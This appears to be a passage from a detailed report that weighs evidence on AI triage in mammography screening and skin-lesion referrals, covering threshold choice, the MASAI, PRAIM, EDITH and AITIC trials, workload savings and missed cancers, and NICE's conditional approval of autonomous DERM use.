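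Clearing at 0.20 in Bernstein and colleagues' data would spare 5,803 women a false recall, or 41 for each cancer missed. Clearing at 0.05 would spare 2,444, or 81 for each cancer missed. Both ratios are well below 162, so saved reading time would have to make up the difference. It probably can't, because a recall takes far more of a radiologist's time than a reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind allowed an hour for a recall and a minute for a reading. On those timings, even the European figure of 111 false recalls per cancer is equivalent to more than 6,000 readings.

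Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are difficult to define and justify. The estimate also assumes that present practice is right, which a new technology might lead people to question. It can't fix the threshold precisely, but it suggests that 131 readings is far too low. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to two earlier data sets, one American and one Norwegian, they found no significant benefit from clearing cases at any threshold. In the American data, the loss was small until the AI cleared more than about 30% of cases.

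### A million Norwegian examinations

The best evidence on the trade-off between clearing more cases and missing more cancers with a commercial product comes from Norway, where two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a system called Vara on examinations from 2004 to 2021. The programme had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were interval cancers, which were diagnosed within two years after screening.

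The team ranked all the examinations by score and counted the cancers in the lowest 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts. Each cleared case saves two readings, because the programme uses double reading.

| Share cleared | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Readings saved per screen-detected cancer lost, compared with the row above | Share of the remaining interval cancers that readers would have to find to break even |
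|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 48,400 | 1% |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 4,700 | 9% |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 2,200 | 21% |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 900 | 61% |

Clearing the lowest-scoring 70% would miss 107 of the screen-detected cancers (1.8%) and clear 625 of the interval cancers (34.5%). The 625 add no misses to present practice, because screening had already failed to find them. Two radiologists had read the images, and the women had either received a normal result or been recalled without a cancer being found. If the AI had cleared these women instead, their cancers would still have surfaced when they did. The 625 therefore count towards the gross false omission rate but not the net one.

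If nobody opens the images, the service loses the chance that a better reader, or the same reader with help from AI, might spot some of those 625 cancers in future. Readers would still check the examinations of the 1,187 women whose interval cancers were above the threshold, and 344 of all the interval cancers were among the 3% of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. Readers would need to find about 9% of the 1,187 to offset the 107 losses. This is far more plausible than the 23% that the American data require for a caseload reduction half as large, though nobody has measured whether readers would achieve either figure.

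If every interval cancer counts as a miss, clearing the lowest-scoring 70% of cases lowers the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. The drop is small, but the 107 lost cancers were not obviously harmless. Of these, 91 were invasive, and 15 of the 89 with a known grade were of the highest grade. Some were not subtle either, since in 12 cases both radiologists had rated the images at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion.

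At roughly the same caseload reduction, Vara cleared 1.8% of the cancers that Norwegian readers had found, while Mirai cleared about 20% of those that American radiologists had found. The software may explain much of the gap, but so may differences in the images and the readers, and Bernstein and colleagues did not set out to rate Mirai. Still, the comparison shows that a caseload reduction that is safe with one system may be unsafe with another.

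A live service also has to fix a score in advance, because it can't rank a million examinations before it decides. The same score may clear a very different share of cases on another machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that for one product in a Swiss programme, J was highest at a score of 16, 30 or 37, depending on the mammography machine, so each site needs its own calibration.

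### Two thresholds with the same predictive value

A study from the University of California, Los Angeles, with Hannah Milch as senior author, shows how little the negative predictive value helps with the choice. According to ITN's *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025), the team applied a commercial system to 26,693 digital mammograms from 2010 to 2019. The system sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, and the team tried two thresholds, with these results:

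| | Sensitivity | Share flagged | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% | 99.8% |
| AI, intermediate and elevated risk | 94.0% | 41.8% | 99.9% |
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% | 99.9% |

The lower threshold catches three-quarters of the cancers that the higher one would miss, but the negative predictive value changes by a tenth of a percentage point. For a smaller group of women screened with tomosynthesis, AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports a negative predictive value of 99.8% at both thresholds, although one caught 78.4% of the cancers and the other 89.2%.

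The study calls the share of mammograms flagged a recall rate, and a recall rate of 41.8% would be intolerable. But if the AI only decides which mammograms a person reads, radiologists would read that 41.8% and the AI would clear the other 58.2%, including 6% of the cancers. The higher threshold would clear 86% of the mammograms and about a quarter of the cancers. The net losses would probably be smaller, because the radiologists missed 11.4% of the cancers themselves and may also have missed some of those the AI would clear.

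### Starting from the misses a service will accept

A service would do better to state first how many additional missed cancers it will accept, and then see how much work that allows it to save. If it starts with a workload target, such as halving its readings, the number of cancers it misses will depend on that target. The additional missed cancers should be those that its own readers catch today, and the service should not offset them with extra detections until someone has measured those.

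A practice that screens 20,000 women a year with one reader each might accept two additional missed cancers a year. To set the threshold, it would run the AI on several years of old mammograms with known outcomes and count the cancers that its readers caught but the AI would have cleared at each threshold. If its results matched those of Bernstein and colleagues, two a year would correspond to about 11 in their whole sample, which puts the threshold at 0.03. The AI would then clear 21% of cases, saving about 4,200 readings a year, or 48 hours at the Norwegian average reading time. If its results instead matched Norway's, the practice could clear nearly 70% of cases with the same tolerance.

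Eleven is a small count, though, so the true figure could easily be as high as 18. To be 95% confident of staying within its limit, the practice has to lower the threshold to 0.02, which halves the saving to 10% of cases.

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, build this kind of allowance into the method. They choose the threshold on a fifth of the cases, apply it once, unchanged, to the rest, and report an upper limit for the cancer rate among the cases the AI dismisses. Their data from Newfoundland show why the threshold needs to be tested on the remaining cases. The first fifth contained 30 cancers, so missing even one would have put sensitivity below the 98% target, and a single woman's score could determine the threshold. One of the five versions of their model then missed the target on the remaining cases.

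The best version dismissed about 20% of those cases, with 99% confidence that no more than 0.70% of the dismissed women had cancer. That limit is not very reassuring, because it is close to the 0.76% cancer rate among all women in Bernstein and colleagues' sample. Cancer was three times as common in the Newfoundland test cases as in that sample.

A fixed tolerance also fails to account for what the service gains in return, a weakness Van Calster and colleagues identify in any rule of the form "at least 90% sensitivity". The practice should therefore also check the last step before the limit. In the American data, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 clears another 12,759 cases and misses nine more cancers, saving about 16 hours of reading for each additional cancer missed. The practice may decide that this saving does not justify the missed cancers, even if its limit allows them. Patients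 should have a say in that decision because, as Wynants and colleagues note, their valuations tend to differ from doctors'.

Clearing low-scoring cases may save fewer hours than the number of readings suggests, because these cases are probably the quickest to read. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind estimate that screen reading takes up 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway, so even halving it would free less than 5% of their time. They also calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more time than halving the readings would free. A practice that would save 48 hours a year at the miss rate it tolerates might reasonably decide to keep reading every case.

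## Judging the trials in which a person still reads every mammogram

A screening programme in which two people read each mammogram can drop most of the second readings and still have someone look at every woman's images. The strongest evidence for doing this comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Germany's PRAIM study, which was much larger, kept both readers and let them choose whether to use the software. EDITH, a British trial planned to be larger still, enrolled its first women in November 2026.

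### How MASAI divided the work

Four screening sites in south-west Sweden randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, half to ordinary double reading and half to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the image archive assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did.

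In the AI group, a product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The vendor had calibrated Transpara to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had a single reader.

Readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and readers were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. For roughly the top 1% of scores, readers were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They used that exception often and recalled only 39% of these women.

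Only one reader therefore checked a cancer that scored between 1 and 7, and that reader had no marks to look at and knew that the software rated the case low-risk. Hernström and colleagues intended readers to be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high. The danger is that a reader becomes less careful when the software has underrated a cancer, and the count of interval cancers is the best test of whether that happened.

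| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates. Readings fell by 44%.

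### Why the result means "no worse"

The trial's primary outcome was the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Many news reports described this as a 12% reduction.

The trial does not establish a 12% reduction, or any reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The observed difference is 11 women. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

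The trial showed that reading with AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, which only just met that limit and would have been too high for a margin of 15%.

In absolute terms, the margin allowed about 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 19 in a group of this size. Whether that is tolerable is a judgement about harm, much like the choice of a threshold. A stricter margin would have required many more women. Hernström and colleagues had calculated that a 20% margin required 100,000, and a 10% margin would have required three to four times as many.

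Gommers and colleagues also report that, with AI, fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 versus 89 without it), larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48), or of a subtype with a poorer outlook than the common luminal A type (43 versus 59). These differences are encouraging, but the comparison was descriptive, and the categories overlap, so one large, aggressive tumour counts in all three.

### Seventy-six more cancers found, eleven fewer missed

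The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), although the fall in interval cancers was not. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more cancers therefore raises it even if no fewer are missed, and overdiagnosed cancers count as much as lethal ones. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening.

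Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. By the end of follow-up, however, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Some of the 65-cancer gap may be due to chance. The rest must be either cancers still growing undetected in the double-reading group or cancers that would never have caused harm.

The tumour types don't show whether early detection or overdiagnosis explains more of the additional cancers. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers against 6 in the other group, and none of its additional cases of ductal carcinoma in situ were low-grade. The next screening round should help, because early detection should reduce the number of cancers found in the AI group next time, while overdiagnosis would not.

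### How far the Swedish result travels

An expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* lists the trial's main limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Of the 16 readers, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Their experience matters a lot because only one person reads most women's mammograms in this design, so a service with less experienced readers can't assume it would get the same result.

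Swedish screening also differs from English screening. MASAI's sites recalled about 2% of women, half the rate in Quinn and colleagues' English data, and screened women from age 40 at intervals of 18 months to two years. England screens every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram. The trial recorded no data on ethnicity. It also has no mortality result, so nobody yet knows whether reading with AI prevents more deaths than double reading.

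MASAI also tested the scores, the marks, the single reading and the instruction to recall the highest-scoring women as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A service that adopted only the single reading would take on the risk without the parts that may have produced the gain.

A new site might also see a smaller benefit at first. AI had increased cancer detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women analysed, and by 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. That added trust may not be a good thing if the software's next version is worse.

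### PRAIM's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study used a prompt that appears only when the reader's assessment differs from the software's. At least one of the two readers used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women, and neither did for the other 201,079.

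The software, Vara, tags the least suspicious examinations as normal, and readers can see the tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious examinations, it has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the images without any marks. If the radiologist flags the case, no alert appears. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious, the software reopens the case, outlines the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to decide again. The radiologist can keep or change the original decision.

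In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. In 2,233 of them, a radiologist had called the images unsuspicious and so saw the alert. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these examinations, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

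The PRAIM team writes that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. Every woman had two readers, and for more than half of the AI group only one of them used the AI viewer, so the other may have flagged some of the 204 without help. The study's estimated overall gain is one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, or about 260 in this group, so most of the 204 could well be real gains. But the confidence interval runs from about 80 to 440.

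Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The team plans to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Instead of waiting that long, a service with this kind of alert could ask a second person to check every rejected alert, which in PRAIM would have meant fewer than five extra checks per 1,000 women.

The readers also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and found 20 cancers among them.

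### When readers choose which cases get the AI

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read all the normal-tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because for much of the study the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious cases, and annotations made in it did not transfer well to the consensus conference.

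As a result, difficult cases, and therefore cancers, tended to end up in the control group. Comparing the groups directly would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. The team noticed this during data collection and changed its analysis plan. For each examination, it estimated how likely the AI viewer was to be used, given the pair of radiologists and the software's tag, and gave the most weight to examinations where the chance was close to even.

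| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

PRAIM's main results, 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%) with no more recalls, are adjusted. Without the adjustment, the AI group has more recalls, and a smaller share of them find cancer. The adjustment may well be right, because some pairs of radiologists recall far more women than others and the pairs differed in how often they used the viewer. The team also simulated a sham intervention to check whether the method would produce a false benefit, and got an average difference of 0.8%. The range around that figure, from −9.9% to +11.6%, is wide enough that a fair amount of bias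 could remain. Weighting also can't correct for anything besides the tag that influenced a radiologist's choice of whether to use the viewer, such as a lump visible at first glance.

The additional cancers found in PRAIM look less valuable than those found in MASAI. After adjustment, ductal carcinoma in situ accounts for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval includes no change, and detection of high-grade invasive cancers fell. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show whether finding more cancers led to fewer being missed. The safety net is a promising way to catch cancers that a reader overlooks, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

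### What other studies add

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to the end of 2025, just too early to include MASAI's interval cancers, and pooled the studies separately by design. Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, showed a pooled 22% increase in cancer detection, with a confidence interval of 8 to 37%. Three randomised or paired trials showed a pooled 13% increase, but the confidence interval ranged from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase.

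Ciurescu and colleagues distrust the more precise figure because they think more optimistic results from weaker study designs usually indicate confounding. They rate the certainty of the non-randomised evidence as very low and that of MASAI alone as moderate. They also advise against using the 13%, because the three trials used AI differently. MASAI used it for triage and marking. ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, replaced one of two readers with AI and found 4% more cancers. AI-STREAM, in Korea, gave AI support to radiologists reading alone and found about 14% more.

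The Korean study is therefore the closest match for an American practice with one reader per case. Such a practice might hope to find more cancers, but not to cut its reading workload by 44%, as MASAI did.

A vendor cannot promise that saving, because it depends on where the threshold is set. Ciurescu and colleagues call the workload saved "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology", and declined to pool it. In MASAI's design, every woman's mammogram gets one reading, and those above the threshold get another. Double reading for the top 7% takes 107 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which saves 46%. The published figure is 44%, apparently because the totals count each consensus meeting as two more readings. If the top 30% had two readers, the saving would be 35%.

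Sossavi and colleagues report that triage cut initial readings by 44 to 70% across the studies they reviewed. In a double-reading programme, a reduction of more than 50% means that no person read some women's images. Judging whether a reduction is safe also requires the threshold that produced it and the number of cancers missed at that threshold.

### Readings saved and minutes saved

MASAI's workload figure counts readings, which vary greatly in length. Norwegian readings averaged 41 seconds, but Hovda, Holen and Hofvind found a median of 25 seconds, because a minority of slow readings raised the average. They did not time cases by AI score, but they point out that low-scoring cases may need less time and that high-scoring ones are likely to be more complex. Triage drops the second reading for low-scoring cases and keeps it for high-scoring ones.

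In PRAIM, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If a programme with these reading times dropped the second reading for every normal-tagged case, it would save 30% of its readings but only 23% of its reading time. Part of the difference in reading time may come from the tag itself, since a reader who sees "normal" may hurry, and the AI viewer offered a separate list of normal-tagged cases for fast reading. A reader who knows that no colleague will look at the case might also slow down, and a count of readings would show neither change in speed.

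Additional recalls and consensus discussions can also use up the time saved on reading. The Norwegian team allows one minute for a reading and an hour for a recall, so each additional recall uses up the time saved on 60 readings. The team allows five minutes for a consensus discussion between two or three radiologists, so each additional discussion uses up the time saved on about 12.

MASAI does well on this test. Its AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, which would save about 807 hours under the Norwegian time allowances. It also had 65 more consensus meetings and 83 more recalls, which would take about 97 hours. The net saving is about 710 hours, 12% less than the saving from readings alone.

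Other programmes could lose much more of the time saved. In Norway, replacing one reader with AI would save the equivalent of 3.3 full-time radiologists. If the software's disagreements with the remaining reader raised the consensus rate from 7.2% to 10%, the programme would lose about a third of that saving. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing the second reader may just move the work to arbitration. Installing the software, testing it locally and monitoring it also take up the time of radiologists and physicists, who are already scarce.

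Even MASAI's 710 hours, for 53,000 women, amount to little more than half of one full-time post by Norwegian working hours. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* suggests that success in EDITH could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. On the Norwegian allowances, dropping one reading for each of England's 2.15 million screens a year would save about 28 full-time posts. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible only if it counts people who would each get back a small part of their week.

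### What EDITH can settle

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and should expand to about 30 centres across the UK. It aims to recruit 660,000 women, a figure rounded up to "nearly 700,000" in official announcements.

Accounts of the trial's design differ. In dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, human experts sort the mammograms into high and low likelihood of cancer. According to University of Warwick's *EDITH*, the trial's own page, the AI does the sorting, and only in one of the three groups. The trial registry's entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives the fullest description.

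In the control group, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the first AI group, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed. According to the registry, the AI replaces the second reader, although this description, from University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), could suggest a check on top of double reading.

In the other AI group, the AI rates each case first. One person then reads the low-likelihood cases and two people read the high-likelihood ones, all knowing the AI's rating. This is close to MASAI's design, except that cases with very high scores always go to arbitration. In every group, disagreements about recall also go to arbitration.

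At least one person reads every mammogram in the trial. According to the registry, at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to recalls, because a woman whose mammogram one reader and the AI both classify as clear can get her normal result after a single human reading.

The trial randomises clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on one day are in the same group. Each centre runs all three groups with one AI product, which the trial assigns at random. If the AI can't read a woman's images, two people read them, but she still counts in her assigned group. The results will therefore include the effects of software failures, such as the timeouts that left thousands of women in GEMINI without an AI reading.

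The trial's two primary outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The target for detection is at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, which the trial's designers took from MASAI. For recalls, an AI group passes if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. Under the Norwegian time allowances, two more recalls per 1,000 women would take two hours, about an eighth of the reading time that dropping the second reader saves.

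EDITH should be able to show whether the gain seen in MASAI also occurs with other software, in British clinics and with three years between screens. It also compares triage with replacing the second reader, which no earlier randomised trial has done. Its secondary outcomes include results by ethnicity and breast density. They also include the number of cancers found at the next screen, which will help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. Towards the end of the trial, the team will run the competing AI systems on the same stored mammograms, which is fairer than comparing results between centres.

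The trial may also show whether the 12% difference in interval cancers in MASAI was due to chance. At England's rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each group of 220,000 would have around 660, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI's two groups. If the true ratio were 0.88, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.79 to 0.98, which would narrowly exclude no difference. This estimate assumes full recruitment and ignores the grouping of women by clinic day.

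The trial's registered outcomes don't include deaths from breast cancer. The trial also can't show whether it is safe to clear mammograms that nobody reads, which Spain's AITIC trial tested. In February 2025, long before the first woman joined this trial, the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) already stated that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently".

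The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. The registered timetable has the last women joining in November 2028, so the three-year count of interval cancers can't be complete before the end of 2031. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says the trial won't quickly fix the shortage of radiologists, and that over 20% of breast imaging specialists will reach retirement by 2030. Some services will probably have to decide about single reading when only MASAI's interval cancer results are available.

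## Letting the AI clear cases without a human reader

In both MASAI and EDITH, at least one person looks at every woman's mammogram. A trial in Córdoba, in southern Spain, has tested letting the AI clear some mammograms alone. In England, hospitals are already allowed to discharge some people with suspected skin cancer based on a software result alone. Since 1998, American laboratories have been able to file some cervical slides without anyone looking at them.

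### AITIC: two strategies for the same women

The Córdoba trial, AITIC, included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes how every examination went through two reading strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination independently. In the AI strategy, Transpara, the product that MASAI tested, first rated each examination's risk. Those rated low-risk received a normal result with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

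| | Women | Change in readings | Change in cancers found | Change in recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31,301 | −63.6% | +1.0 per 1,000 | +0.7 points |
| Digital mammography | 17,333 | −62.1% | +1.6 per 1,000 | +1.3 points |
| Tomosynthesis | 13,968 | −65.5% | No significant change | No significant change |

Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4%). The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, an increase of 14.8%. According to the trial's abstract, the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. Under the Norwegian time allowances, the extra recalls, about 220, would take up about a third of the time saved on reading.

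Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers, and that a higher proportion of the invasive cancers it found were of the lowest grade.

### What radiologists found among the cleared women

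Two radiologists read every examination that the AI did not clear, so the 63.6% reduction in readings means that the AI cleared the same share of women, about 19,900. Two radiologists also read every cleared examination under the standard strategy, so AITIC can show what radiologists would have found in them.

ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, while standard reading missed 54. That is a difference of 43, but the detection rates imply that the AI strategy found only about 30 more cancers. The counts would fit the rates if the 11 included only cancers in cleared examinations and the radiologists reading with AI support missed about 13 others. Either way, the cleared examinations contained at most 11 cancers that standard double reading found.

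Eleven cancers among 19,900 women is about one in 1,800 women, and up to 5.6% of the roughly 197 cancers that standard reading found. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues simulated clearing 70% of Norwegian examinations with a different product and found that 1.8% of cancers would be missed.

The way Córdoba recalls women may explain part of this difference. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, describes a service with no arbitration, where a woman goes for further tests if either reader asks for them. In ten of the 11 cases (reported as 91%), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. With arbitration, a third reader might have dismissed some of those ten.

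The trial's abstract gives no count of interval cancers, and a complete count would have been hard to include. Córdoba screens women every two years, so the last participants were not due back until January 2026, two months before the paper came out.

Follow-up will be of limited use for judging clearing. Two radiologists also read the images of every cleared woman, so any interval cancer among those women is one that standard reading missed too, and it would not add to the 11. A paired trial also cannot show how many interval cancers the AI strategy would have had on its own, because the women whose cancers only the standard readers caught went on to have tests and treatment. Measuring that would take a trial that randomises women to be cleared by the AI or read by radiologists.

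### Where the additional cancers came from

Clearing an examination cannot find a cancer, so the whole gain in cancer detection in AITIC came from the 36% of examinations that two radiologists read with AI support. A programme could keep that gain and still have one person read each low-risk examination, which would save about 32% of its readings instead of 64%.

The case for clearing therefore depends on how many cancers the one remaining reader would catch. A single reader would probably have caught about six of the 11: the one that both standard readers saw and half of the ten that only one of them saw. Finding those six would mean reading 19,900 mammograms, which is about 3,300 readings per cancer, or 38 hours per cancer at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds a reading. A service that considers this too much reading to find one cancer would let the AI clear these women.

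The single readings would take about 227 hours in total. The AI strategy's additional recalls would take about the same time by the Norwegian time allowances, and the strategy found about 30 more cancers than standard reading. This is fairly good evidence that an hour spent on suspicious cases finds more cancer than an hour spent on low-risk ones. But a programme may not have to choose between them, because 227 hours is not much for 31,301 women over almost two years.

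### Skin lesions: DERM in the NHS

In England, a GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently to a specialist service, which should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. More than 650,000 people joined this pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 did not get an answer in time, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

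DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, sorts these referrals. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens for skin. The software assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, choosing the more serious if it has features of more than one. If the category is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do. If the category is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for.

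A hospital can run DERM with a "second read", in which a clinician checks each benign result before the patient is discharged, or autonomously, without that check. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway can't go through DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

Unlike a woman whose mammogram an AI clears, a patient whom DERM discharges has already had a GP examine the lesion, and can see it and go back if it changes. But the GP was worried enough to refer the patient urgently, and cancer is about six times as common among patients referred this way as in English breast screening.

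### The cancers that second readers caught

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in north-west England, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist there reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed. Excluding images the software could not analyse, dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions. They discharged 231 and sent 80 for a face-to-face appointment, and 35 of the 80 led to a biopsy.

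Four of the lesions that DERM had called benign were cancers. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and none was a melanoma. The second read caught one cancer for every 78 reviews. Skin Analytics charges £17 for its own dermatologists to review a case, so at that price each cancer caught would cost about £1,300, not counting the cost of the 80 appointments.

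DERM also labelled three other cancers, two basal cell carcinomas and an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer. This trust gave patients with that label a clinic appointment, so dermatologists found all three. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that a trust could give these patients lower priority, and the melanoma might then have had much longer to grow. Checking benign results would not have prevented that delay. A service that drops the second read also needs to decide which of the other labels lead to a prompt appointment.

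DERM's sensitivity in the study was 95.3%, against 88.5% for the dermatologists. The comparison puts the dermatologists at a disadvantage because it counts only the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy request, even though they had been suspicious enough to order the biopsy. It also covers only biopsied lesions, so it leaves out any cancer that DERM and the reviewer both missed among the 231 discharged lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

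NICE's figures from other sites are broadly similar. Skin Analytics' own data from NHS services show a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. The data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome suitable for the calculation. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists judging images remotely. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists.

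The outside group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If DERM assessed every eligible lesion in England, that increase would mean finding roughly 900 more cancers a year. Judging by the north-west England results, most would probably be basal cell carcinomas, but some would be other types of cancer.

A second read can also undo much of the saving DERM is meant to make. NICE reports that second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. In north-west England, they overturned about a quarter, and only 4 of the 80 patients affected had cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Anderson, Lo and Guitera, 2024), a commentary on the two-trust study, notes that the algorithm changed partway through data collection, so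 the older figures may not describe the current version.

### How NICE came to allow autonomous use

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) asked for more research before any use of DERM in the NHS. After consultation, objectors claimed that NICE's committee had breached its process, and a panel agreed that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. The panel decided that the committee's own findings should have led it to recommend DERM while more evidence was collected. The recommendation changed because of how the committee should have weighed the evidence, not because a new study had shown DERM to be safer.

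In May 2025, NICE allowed NHS services to use DERM for three years, on condition that the company gathers the missing evidence. Services may use it autonomously, but NICE wants a clinician to review cases in people with black or brown skin. One of the two main studies had no participants with black skin, and in the other they made up only 1%. DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on people with brown or black skin, but the numbers are small. NICE also asks for accuracy to be monitored regularly.

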